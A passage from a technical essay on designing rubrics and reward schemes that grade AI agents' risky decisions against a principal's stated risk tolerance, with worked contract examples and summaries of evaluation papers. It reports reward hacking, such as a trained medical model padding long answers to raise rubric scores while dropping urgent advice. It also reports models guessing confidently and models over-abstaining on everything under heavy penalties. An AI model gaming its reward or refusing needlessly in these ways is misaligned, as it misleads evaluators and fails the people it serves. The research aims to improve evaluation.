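The remedy is to include some cases in which the middle option is a bad choice. If all the payoffs are ten times larger, for instance, an owner with an R of 500 should take the sure sum, and choosing C loses 709. An agent that always picked C would score zero on that case. A case with payoffs ten times smaller would hardly help, because this owner would lose at most 12 from any of the three choices, and each would score at least 0.88.

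Dhoot and colleagues tested their models on some questions where the wrong answer was too bold for an R of $100 and others where it was too cautious. They also included gambles close to the point where the right answer changes. The larger of the two Google Gemma models they trained was too cautious on every one of these close questions. A test whose wrong answers were all too bold would have missed this, since an agent that always refuses to gamble would pass it.

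### Criteria from a dialogue

Interviewing the principal for every new kind of task takes a lot of time. In *ARCANE*, Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026) trained a language model, called the manager, to do the interviewing and write the rubric. The manager reads a task, asks the principal (the "stakeholder" in the paper) a few questions, and writes a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. Each criterion has its own check, either code or a question for a language model, which scores the work from 0 to 1. A worker agent reads the rubric while doing the task, and the manager uses the weighted sum of the scores to pick the best of several attempts.

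The method assumes that the stakeholder can rank all possible pieces of work consistently and that a weighted sum can reproduce this ranking. The sum only has to put the pieces of work in the right order, even if it is wrong about how much better one is than another.

Masters and colleagues used 219 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional work such as preparing spreadsheets and reports. Expert annotators wrote a rubric of about 9 to 12 criteria for each task, and the researchers treated these rubrics as the stakeholders' true preferences. They trained the manager on 175 tasks and tested it on the other 44.

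Training had two stages. In the first, the manager learned from artificial dialogues in which another model played the stakeholder and gave answers that fitted the expert's rubric. The second stage used reinforcement learning. The manager proposed several rubrics for a task, the worker did the task under each, and the manager's reward was the score of the resulting work on the expert's rubric, minus a charge for asking questions and running checks. These are the average scores on the expert rubrics for the 44 test tasks:

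| Rubric given to the worker | One attempt | Best of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| The manager's, after the first stage | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| The manager's, after both stages | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| The expert's own | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With eight attempts to choose from, the fully trained manager closed about 70% of the gap between having no rubric and having the expert's. Its lead over the partly trained manager was statistically significant but uneven, with better results on 22 tasks and worse results on 19. Its rubrics also ranked attempts more like the expert's did, scoring 0.87 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.80 for rubrics the untrained model wrote without dialogue. The improvement was largest in legal and communication work, while agreement on operational tasks fell by about 8%.

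These results show that the manager can recover an expert's rubric by questioning a model that plays the stakeholder, but not how well it would draw out the wishes of a real person, who may not have settled preferences before the questions start.

The format allows a rubric to express an attitude to risk. A criterion could read "chooses the contract with the highest certainty equivalent at R = 500", with a few lines of code as the check. But the tasks gave the manager no reason to learn to write such a criterion, because they asked for finished documents, not choices among gambles. R also can't be inferred from rankings of finished work, because the owners with an R of 100, 500 and 2,000 all prefer a sure 300 to a sure 200. Their rankings differ only when the options are uncertain. Because ARCANE aims only to get the order right, its scores need not reflect that choosing B costs the owner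 almost four times as much as choosing A.

The penalty for asking questions could be another obstacle. It equals log(1 + 0.1e + 0.5m + h) / log 16, where e, m and h are the numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. Before any rescaling, the penalty is about 0.03 for one easy question and 0.25 for one hard question, while the finished work scores between 0 and 1. A question about certainty equivalents would probably count as hard. A manager trained mostly on tasks without risk would learn that such questions are not worth the penalty, so the author should put R in the task description instead of relying on the manager to ask.

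### Criteria learned from a person's history

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PARL, a method that builds a rubric from up to ten texts a person has written, without asking the person any questions. A language model proposes yes-or-no items that each describe one trait of the person's writing, then checks each item against those texts and keeps only the consistent ones. Under a strict setting, an item must fit all the texts. A new text's score is the unweighted share of the remaining items that it meets.

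Rubric items that fit one person's past texts may fit everyone else's too. Qiu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to reward the model for items that the person's latest text met and AI imitations did not. Without this contrast, the model wrote items so general that nearly every Amazon review passed. With it, people's own reviews met all the items on their rubrics 93.1% of the time, against 90.5% for the best imitation. The gap was wider for Reddit posts (84.8% against 77.0%) and narrower for news headlines (83.2% against 81.4%). With only two past reviews per person, however, the best imitation passed more often than the person's own writing, and the rubrics became useful only with about five or more.

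All of this concerns style, but suppose an author applied the same method to the owner's past decisions. At R = 500, the owner takes option C at the stated payoffs, option B when the payoffs are ten times smaller and option A when they are ten times larger. The item "avoids any possible loss" fails on the small gamble, "picks the highest average" fails on the other two, and "prefers a sure sum" fits only the large one. The filter would delete all three and might keep something irrelevant, such as "decides within a day". An item that refers to R = 500 would survive, but only if the model proposed it. Yes-or-no items without numbers can't record a willingness to take risks that changes with the stakes, though they can record fixed habits.

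A fitted formula can record it. Wang and colleagues had ten people pick stocks from the same list of ten over 23 simulated decisions, and described each person's preferences as

utility = average return − λ × variance − γ × largest fall

where λ and γ measure how much the person dislikes ups and downs and large falls. They then searched for the λ and γ that made the person's actual choices most likely. To check the results, financial experts translated each pair of numbers into a short description, and the participants rated how well it fitted them at 7.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9. People often rate descriptions of themselves generously, so a fairer test would also have shown them someone else's.

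These numbers express an attitude to risk, but they are hard to transfer because Wang and colleagues rescaled each quantity relative to the other stocks on offer at that step before applying the formula. The same λ therefore penalises a given amount of variance more when the ten stocks are similar than when they differ widely. Fixed weights had the same problem in the supplier example when the range of delays changed. An R in dollars avoids it because its meaning doesn't depend on the other options.

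The past choices may also be a poor standard. In this benchmark, models that ranked stocks well by the fitted utility often failed to match what people picked. Wang and colleagues report results for the two standards separately. A rubric author who derives items from a principal's history should show the principal where the fitted utility and the past choices disagree, and ask which one the agent should follow.

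### Wording that does not take sides

Even with R in the record, an author can slip a preference for caution or boldness into the wording of an item. Agent-ValueBench is a useful model for avoiding this. Dong and colleagues built 4,335 tasks for AI agents, each of which sets two values, such as care and authority, against each other. They treat values as priorities rather than moral labels, so neither value in a pair is the right answer. Each task has one set of items for each value, and the grader scores both sets on the same scale, from 0 for no support to 2 for clear support, with a description of the behaviour that earns each score.

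Several of their rules apply directly to caution and boldness. Items may not reward general virtues of a "good agent". Failing to do something does not count as support for the opposite value, so an agent does not show caution merely by never considering option B. The grader relies mainly on what the agent did, and less on the reasons it gave.

The researchers checked the items on 1,200 runs by recording which value's reference behaviours each run followed more closely. This matched the items' overall verdict 90.6% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels on the reference behaviours, the match fell to 12.8%, as expected if the items distinguish the two values. The check tests only internal consistency, because the items come from those same reference behaviours. The researchers also treated scores within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale as a tie. The model grader agreed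 with psychologists on the direction of 92 out of 100 runs with this rule, and 88 without it.

Agent-ValueBench measures which way an agent leans, while a decision rubric also has to establish whether the lean suits the principal. An author can keep the two apart. One pair of items would describe the behaviour neutrally:

- "Gives up average profit to reduce the possible loss."
- "Accepts a larger possible loss to raise average profit."

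Neither item earns points by itself. The choice item then gives credit according to the record, and the two items together show whether a wrong choice was too cautious or too bold for this principal.

The swap test is also easy to run on a finished rubric. The author replaces the owner's R of 500 with 100 and then with 2,000, and each time scores three sample answers that choose A, B and C with equally good explanations. The answer that chose A should get the full score in the first case, and the answer that chose B should get it in the second. If the answer that chose A still scores highest at an R of 2,000, some item other than the one that grades the choice is rewarding caution, and the author should reword it.

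## How points, weights and penalties carry a risk attitude of their own

The rubric for the three contracts scored the agent's choice against the owner's record, so an agent that chose option C earned the same points however the contract turned out. Many evaluators instead score results, such as money earned, tasks completed or questions answered correctly, because results are easier to observe. The agent's choice among uncertain options then becomes a gamble for points.

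Reinforcement learning moves an agent towards whatever earns the most points on average, so the points work as its utility function. An agent trained on results will tend to acquire the risk attitude built into the points, even if the rubric also includes an item that calls for caution.

### Points for results

Suppose a grader awards one point for every $100,000 a contract earns and takes one away for every $100,000 it loses. Options A, B and C average 2, 3.5 and 2.5 points, so the agent learns to take B. That suits the owner with an R of 2,000 (in thousands of dollars) but not the owner with an R of 500. Awarding points in proportion to money trains the agent to be risk-neutral, even though the scale appears to carry no risk attitude.

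An agent graded only pass or fail does best by maximising its chance of reaching the pass mark, because its grade doesn't depend on how far above or below the mark it lands.

| Pass mark | A passes | B passes | C passes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 100% | 50% | 100% | A or C |
| Gain of at least 150 | 100% | 50% | 80% | A |
| Gain of at least 250 | 0% | 50% | 80% | C |
| Gain of at least 500 | 0% | 50% | 0% | B |

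Raising the mark from 250 to 500 teaches the agent to gamble, even if the author only wants better work. Only B can reach 500, and losing 200 now scores the same as earning 300. The "no loss" mark gives A and C the same score, although C is worth 39 more than A to the owner with an R of 500.

A pass mark is right when the principal's situation has a threshold, for example when a business needs 500 by next month to survive.

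The minimum and maximum scores on a scale also affect how much risk it rewards. Suppose the grader gives 0 points for any loss and up to 10 for a profit of 900. B then averages 5 points, C 2.8 and A 2.2. B's lead is larger than its average profit would justify, because its loss of 200 can't take the score below 0. A minimum score therefore encourages gambling. If the scale instead reaches 10 points at a profit of 300, C averages 8.3, A 6.7 and B 5. B now comes last because most of its profit earns no points, so a maximum score discourages gambling.

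An author who must score results can still use the principal's attitude, by converting each payoff with the principal's utility function and stretching the answers to fit the scale:

| Payoff | Points in proportion to money | Points at R = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 900 | 10 | 10 |

With the points in the last column, C averages 6.6, A 6.2 and B 5.0, which matches this owner's ranking. The conversion corrects the incentive in training, where similar choices come up thousands of times and luck averages out. A single grade still depends on luck, so an agent that chose C and earned only 50 would get 4.4 points, while an agent that chose B and won would get 10.

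### Separate items for profit and safety

Weights can carry a risk attitude even when the grader scores only the choice. Suppose an author writes one item for average profit and another for safety, meaning the worst possible result, and scores the three contracts on each item from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A gets 0 for profit and 1 for safety, and B gets the reverse. C gets 0.33 for profit and 0.63 for safety.

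If profit has less than half the weight, A wins. If it has more than half, B wins. At exactly half, A and B tie on 0.50 and C gets 0.48. No choice of weights makes C win, so the author can't use weights to express what the owner with an R of 500 wants.

The result changes if the safety item measures the chance of a loss. A and C then both get 1 for safety and B gets 0, so C wins at any profit weight up to 0.6, and A never wins outright. The author's choice of measure therefore affects which option wins before anyone discusses weights. A single item scored by certainty equivalent, like the one in the last section, avoids this problem because R already combines profit and risk.

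### What a mistake should cost

An agent can often decline to answer, or return a decision to its principal. Whether it should depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. (This L is a penalty, unrelated to the L in the credit formula for the choice item.) An agent that is right with probability p expects

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

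points from answering, which is more than 0 only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 therefore makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

With a threshold of 75%, an author can score a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer as 1, 0 and −3, or as 1, 0.75 and 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, which here would be 0.25, 0 and −0.75. These scales set the same threshold because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, never changes which option has the highest average.

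Grading answers only as right or wrong sets L to 0. A test-taker should then always guess, because a guess might earn a point and abstaining cannot. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argued that language models still confidently state falsehoods because most of the tests that developers compete on reward guessing in this way. It also noted that some human exams, such as earlier versions of the American SAT, took off marks for wrong answers.

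The same researchers, most of them from OpenAI, developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). They reviewed ten prominent benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that very little. They also compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but deducting one point for each error gives it a score of −56.2 per hundred questions, compared with −4.8 for GPT-5-mini.

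The right penalty for a bad decision depends on the principal. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that a made-up elevator capacity does more harm than a made-up acronym. Suppose an agent can settle a purchase itself or return it to the owner. Compared with returning it, a good decision gains 100 and a bad one loses 300. For a risk-neutral owner the penalty is 300/100 = 3, so the agent should decide when it is at least 75% sure. For a cautious owner, the rubric's author should use the ratio of the utilities, which gives a penalty of 4.5 and a threshold of 82% at R = 500. At R = 100, the penalty is about 30 and the threshold is 97%.

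Partial credit also affects whether an agent will ask. In the last section, an agent that always chose C would earn an average credit of 0.85 across the three principals. If the record leaves out R and asking earns less than 0.85, an agent that knows this will pick C without asking. The author can score asking on the same scale as the choice. On the owner's scale, an agent loses all the credit for a loss of 100, so a question that causes the owner a loss of 2 in time and delay should earn 0.98, and an agent would then ask.

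### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule next to each question, which they call an open rubric. This helps only if models act on the rule.

In early tests, models mostly did not adjust to the stated penalty for a wrong answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced RiskEval, a test in which the prompt sets a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points and the model can answer or abstain. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The models tested, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, still answered almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

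The researchers then asked each model how confident it was and applied the threshold to that figure themselves, which improved every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano went from −0.69 to about 0 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. A model that always abstained would have scored 0, so even with the right rule none of them gained from answering. Overconfidence is part of the problem, and Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%. A penalty gives a model a reason to abstain when it is unsure, but it can't make the model's confidence accurate.

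Kalai and colleagues got somewhat better results with four larger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Stating the rule also changed which methods looked worthwhile. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer competing on accuracy would have dropped the method. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

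A model may abstain often without responding to the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of small open models on short factual questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at 90% than at 50%. Larger open models also barely responded to the threshold, but Moon did not test the leading commercial models.

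An evaluator should therefore give the agent the same cases under at least two penalties. An agent that hands nine in ten decisions back to its principal whatever the penalty is cautious, but it isn't adjusting to the principal's risk attitude.

Training with the penalty works better than stating it in a prompt. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that eleven leading models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, whatever penalty the prompt announced. They then trained small models with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong one. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 1 cut errors from 15% to below 2%. The trained model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned which puzzles it was likely to get wrong.

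On harder problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics, the effect was weaker but in the same direction:

| | No penalty | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 11.4% | 2.75% |
| Abstentions | close to 0% | 34% |
| Accuracy when answering | 88.6% | 95.8% |

A model trained this way keeps the risk attitude it was trained with. On the puzzles, the model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 still averaged 0.56 when each error lost 20. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on many penalties, stating the current one in the prompt. It adjusted to the stated penalty in the right direction but only weakly, and it didn't match the models trained for one penalty each. A developer whose agent serves owners with different risk attitudes therefore can't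 yet rely on one trained model to adjust to each owner.

A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, as the RiskEval researchers did. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and accepted the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this beat the "I abstain" instruction for all twelve models. But when Moon set up the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, the scores at a 75% threshold fell below those for never answering. A developer would therefore need to set up the conversion on past cases of the kind the agent will face.

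### Easy points that make up for a serious mistake

Most rubrics add up their items, so points on one item can make up for points lost on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies the effect of this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that the researchers trained to answer medical questions, with the weighted sum of a rubric's items as the reward.

After training, they measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria, written by practising physicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

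The trained model's answers were four times as long. Told only "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. A language model, not clinicians, scored both measures. However, two grading models that compared answers without a rubric also chose the untrained model's, one in about two thirds of cases and the other in more than nine tenths.

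The researchers traced the fall to the way the reward adds up points. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can earn the same number of points, but the reminder is far easier to produce. To check this before any training, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. An answer that dropped the decision and added a medical term could therefore score higher than the original.

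They then kept the criteria and changed how these became a reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
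| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In the grouped version, a group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping recovered only about a third of the loss, and ProRubric 38%. The groups' scores are still added together, so an answer can gain by covering more groups. The untrained model also had an advantage on appropriateness, because its short, conservative answers left out most of what the detailed criteria asked for.

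Under the weighted sum, appropriateness also fell in science and general dialogue, though much less than in medicine, and it rose in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss, and the researchers had to rewrite them as well. A decision rubric probably resembles the medical case, since the choice is one item among several and an agent can explain a bad choice fluently.

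The owner's 20-point rubric has this weakness, since an agent that picks option B can still earn 10 points, 4 of them just for explaining the choice well. The author could instead multiply the total for the other items by the credit for the choice. Full marks elsewhere would then give 20 points with C, 12.2 with A and none with B. But an agent that keeps choosing B would get 0 every time and learn nothing from its better attempts. Similarly, when the ProRubric researchers merged all the criteria into one group, every attempt at a question got the same reward about two thirds of the time.

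Grouping criteria also brings in a risk attitude when the group is all-or-nothing, because earning credit only if every criterion is met works like a pass mark. Suppose four criteria have equal weight. One draft is sure to meet three of them, and another has a 40% chance of meeting all four but otherwise meets only one. On average, a weighted sum gives the first draft 0.75 and the second 0.55, while an all-or-nothing group gives them 0 and 0.40, so the group rewards the gamble. Such a group should contain only criteria that are worth little to the principal unless the agent meets them all. Partial credit within groups did about as well in the medical tests (36.3), so an author can often avoid the problem by using it.

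### Hard limits and large penalties

Grouping criteria doesn't protect a hard limit enough. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents with separate scores for safe use of tools, safe inputs to those tools, safe replies and helpfulness. Breaking any non-negotiable criterion gave that whole part of the rubric a penalty score. On one model, the average risk score across four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while accuracy at calling software functions fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%.

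Even so, such a rubric adds up its four parts, so high scores on the others can offset a breach. Suppose each part runs from −1 to 1 and has equal weight, and a breach scores −1. An agent that breaks a rule about tools but is otherwise perfect averages 0.5, the same as an agent that does nothing unsafe but gives no help. Breaking a hard limit therefore has to fail the whole decision, as it does in the owner's rubric.

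The grader also has to apply the limit to an option's possible losses rather than its actual result. Suppose a contract pays 900 with 99% probability and otherwise loses 600, which breaks the owner's limit of 400. If the grader fails only contracts that end up losing more than 400, an agent that signs this one fails 1% of the time, which barely lowers its average score.

Raising the penalty for the rare failure is a poor substitute for checking the terms. On the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues' model learned to abstain on everything when the penalty was 20. An agent facing a very large penalty for rare failures might likewise return every decision to the owner.

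### How well weights match importance

Rubric authors often set weights by judgement, which may be poor. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* examined 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and programming tasks. Of the 48 that allowed a comparison, 10 gave more weight to the less essential criteria. The average correlation between weight and importance was only 0.195. But GPT-5.5 judged importance by playing five expert roles, so some of the mismatch may be the model's error. It also judged what the task required, which may differ from what a principal wants.

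Reading a rubric's items won't reveal a problem with its weights. When researchers deliberately moved weight from essential criteria to minor ones, 16 of their 17 measures of rubric quality did not change, because the items' wording stayed the same.

One response is to set the weights automatically. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than a correct one under equal weights, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. The paper's method has a language model compare the criteria two at a time, seeing each pair in both orders, and treats two criteria as equal if the model's answers disagree. An algorithm then finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model goes through them again. On six sets of paired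 answers, using these weights picked the preferred answer more often than using equal weights did.

The method is better suited to catching mistakes than to expressing a principal's wishes. It works from the question and the criteria, so it estimates what matters in general. It records which criterion in each pair matters more, but not by how much. If it counts the more important one as twice as important, three criteria in a clear order always get weights of about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, whether the third is slightly less important than the second or a hundred times less. It also lacks the ranges that swing weights need.

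An author can use the comparisons to find items whose order looks wrong and then ask the principal about them. The author can also calculate, for each item the principal calls essential, how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails only that item. In the 60 expert rubrics, an answer that failed only the essential criterion with the least weight would keep 95% of the score on average. The owner's 20-point rubric does better on the choice itself, where a failure loses half the points, but option B would still reach a pass mark of 10.

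## Checking whether a decision fits the stated preferences

Good weights don't help if the grader misjudges the choice. When the grader has a record of the principal's preferences, most of that judgement is calculation, which can be done in the same order for every decision.

### The grading procedure

For the owner with a risk tolerance R of 500 (all sums are still in thousands of dollars), the steps are:

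1. List every option the agent could have taken, with the payoffs and chances the agent used. Put the payoffs and chances from the case file next to them.
2. Remove any option that breaks a hard limit in the record. If the agent chose one of these, it fails the whole decision.
3. Calculate the certainty equivalent of each remaining option in code, using the case file's figures and the recorded R.
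4. Subtract the chosen option's certainty equivalent from the best option's. The difference is the loss.
5. Give full credit if the loss is within the record's margin for close calls, which is 10 for this owner. Otherwise, reduce the credit as the loss grows.
6. If there is a loss, find out whether the agent had the facts wrong or departed from the owner's preferences.

The case file should contain only what the agent could have known when it decided. If the agent relied on a document with a wrong figure that it could not check, the grader should use that figure too.

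The margin has to cover the uncertainty in R. Over the owner's range for R, 395 to 515, the gap between options C and A varies only from about 36 to 39, so a margin of 10 is wide enough. If the gap varied by 30, the rubric author would need a wider margin or a better measurement of R.

A program can do steps 3 to 5 and pass the best option and the loss to the model that grades the rest. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) gives some evidence for this division of labour. Six inexpensive model configurations graded answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. For twelve of the questions, Lin removed parts of the rubric and had the same graders re-mark the same answers. Reliability, measured as the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the graders, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. With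 neither, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by about 7 points out of 100. A decision doesn't come with an official answer, so the code produces one by applying the principal's record to the case.

Lin also had the graders mark a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers, because graders can agree and all be wrong. The blank sheet always scored zero and the official answers averaged 99%. A rubric author could check that a fully explained choice of C gets full marks and that an empty answer gets none.

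### Wrong facts or wrong preferences

Suppose the agent chooses option B. It earns nothing for the choice whatever its reason, but the developer needs to know the reason in order to fix the problem. The grader can find it by repeating the calculation with the agent's own figures, and here the answer depends on the chance of winning that the agent assumed:

| Chance of winning the agent used | Value of B on that figure | Loss on the agent's figures | Loss on the true figures | Source of the error |
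|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 94 | 145 | 145 | Preferences |
| 60% | 181 | 58 | 145 | Both |
| 80% | 421 | None | 145 | Facts |

An agent that believed the odds were 80% chose what the owner would have chosen with the same belief. In the middle row, 58 of the loss remains even when calculated with the agent's own figures, and the other 87 comes from overestimating the odds.

An agent can also miss an option. If it compared only A and B and chose A, the one the owner prefers, its error was not finding C. A departure from preferences can also have several causes, and the rubric's item on restating the aims helps distinguish a misreading of R from the others.

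Two errors can also cancel out. An agent that assumes an R of 2,000 and gives B a 40% chance of winning will choose C, which happens to be right for this owner. Once it gets the odds right, it will choose B. Step 6 is therefore worth running on a sample of correct choices too.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of error, misreading the situation and having an unsteady risk attitude. Six models steered a drone in wind, assigned patients an urgency level and invested money, rating the danger each time before choosing how boldly to act. On the drone task, Qwen3-Max's danger ratings for identical conditions varied by about half their average, but similar ratings always led to the same choice, so its problem was reading the situation. On the triage task, Grok 4's danger ratings were steadier, with a variation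 of 12%, but similar ratings led to the same choice only 66% of the time, which points to an unsteady attitude. The method relies on the models' own reports of danger, which may not be what drove their choices.

### Which risk tolerances would justify the choice

The grader can also run the calculation backwards and find the values of R at which the chosen option would have been right.

| Choice | Best when R is | Within 10 of the best when R is |
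|---|---|---|
| A | below about 131 | below about 160 |
| C | about 131 to 1,425 | about 112 to 1,590 |
| B | above about 1,425 | above about 1,290 |

The owner's range for R lies well inside the band for C, so a rougher measurement would have been enough to show that C fits. B is the right choice only for someone with an R of at least 1,425, nearly three times the highest value that fits the owner's answers.

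If a principal's R is somewhere between 1,200 and 1,600, the grader can't tell whether B or C is better, because the range includes the edge at 1,425. The author should ask the principal to choose between option B and a sure 246, since anyone who prefers B has an R above the edge. Until the principal answers, the grader should not treat B or C as a serious mistake. Choosing C when R is 1,600 leaves the principal about 10 worse off, and choosing B when R is 1,200 leaves them about 18 worse off. Asking is more urgent if the agent will make hundreds of similar decisions.

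The values of R that justify a choice can form more than one band. *Sensitivity Analysis of Risk Tolerance* shows that a cautious principal's preference between two investments can reverse at more than one value of R. For example, the alternative to B might be a contract with a 99% chance of paying 200 and a 1% chance of losing 300. B is better when R is above about 912, because its average is higher. B is also better when R is below about 26, because someone that cautious considers almost only the worst case, which is milder for B. Code that looks for the edge should therefore scan the whole range of R instead of stopping at the first reversal. The lower band rarely matters in practice, because the exponential function is unreliable when the payoffs are many times larger than R.

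Walls (2006), in *Financial risk-taking and performance*, used this reverse calculation to estimate the risk tolerance of the 50 largest US oil companies from their exploration budgets between 1983 and 2002. Walls treated the sum a company spent on a group of projects as its certainty equivalent for them and solved the formula for R. In a worked example, a company that pays $3.2 million for a domestic and a foreign project has an R of about $40 million. This method tends to underestimate R, because a company that would have paid more for the projects has a larger R than the price implies.

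The companies' average R was $15.4 million for domestic projects and $26.0 million for foreign ones. For Chevron, the figures were $5 million and $29 million. Walls warns that the method produces part of this gap, because foreign projects are usually larger and riskier, and choosing them raises the estimate of R. A grader who infers R from a few choices faces the same problem, because the estimate depends on which gambles were on offer.

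### Several decisions for one principal

A single choice usually fits a wide range of R. Several choices for the same principal narrow it, because one value should explain them all. When the payoffs are ten times smaller or larger, the bands for the three contracts shrink or grow in proportion:

| Size of payoffs | A fits R | C fits R | B fits R |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | below 13 | 13 to 143 | above 143 |
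| As stated | below 131 | 131 to 1,425 | above 1,425 |
| Ten times | below 1,310 | 1,310 to 14,250 | above 14,250 |

An agent that takes B at the small size, C at the stated size and A at the large size is consistent with any R between 143 and 1,310, which includes the owner's 500. No R is consistent with an agent that takes C every time, because the bands for C at the smallest and largest sizes don't overlap.

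Taking C every time could still be right for a principal, such as the person who squares the chances, whose record contains a risk function. The record might also give a reason for a change in risk attitude, such as "use R = 200 for contracts above 2,000, because a large loss would breach the terms of our bank loan". If it contains neither, the grader should mark the large contract as a departure. A company can have the same problem without an AI agent, as the gap between Chevron's two figures suggests. At Phillips Petroleum, managers used the DISCOVERY software to evaluate exploration projects under one risk policy, according to *Decision Analysis of Exploration Opportunities in the Onshore US*.

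An agent should also never choose a dominated option, meaning one that is no better than another in any respect and worse in at least one. Suppose a fourth contract has an 80% chance of paying 280 and a 20% chance of paying 50. It matches C except that its better payoff is 20 lower, so no value of R can justify choosing it. The credit formula would still give the choice 0.86, because the contract is worth only 14 less than C to the owner. The grader should flag the choice separately, as evidence that the agent didn't compare the options properly and may do worse when more is at stake.

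Economists have a more general test for choices about how to spend a budget. A buyer who picks one bundle of goods when a second is cheaper should not later pick the second when the first is cheaper. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference extends this rule to chains of choices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains Afriat's theorem, which states that a set of such choices fits some utility function if and only if it satisfies the axiom. A looser version works like the margin for close calls, ignoring contradictions that involve only a small part of the budget.

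Like Helzner's consistency measure, the test needs no answer key but can't show that the agent used the principal's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that results for language models depend on the prompt, the model version and the subject, and advises against reading them as evidence of a stable utility function. *Revealed Rationality* suggests fixing one role for each batch of choices. A decision rubric should therefore test each principal's decisions separately, since the decisions of an agent that serves three different principals well should not all fit a single R.

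### Changing only the principal

An agent can pass all these checks for one owner without reading the record if its own habits suit that owner. Sun, Min and colleagues found such habits when they ranked six models from most cautious to boldest. Five kept almost the same rank across the drone, triage and investment tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest on the drone task and the most cautious on the other two.

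To find out whether an agent uses the record, an evaluator can change only the record and run the same case again. The earlier swap test used prepared answers to check the rubric's wording, whereas this test also checks the agent:

| Record | Right choice | Credit for an answer that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| R = 500, reserve 400 | C | 1.00 |
| R = 100, reserve 400 | A | 0.83 |
| R = 2,000, reserve 400 | B | 0.72 |
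| R = 2,000, reserve 150 | C | 1.00 |
| R = 500, reserve 400, owner's name changed | C | 1.00 |

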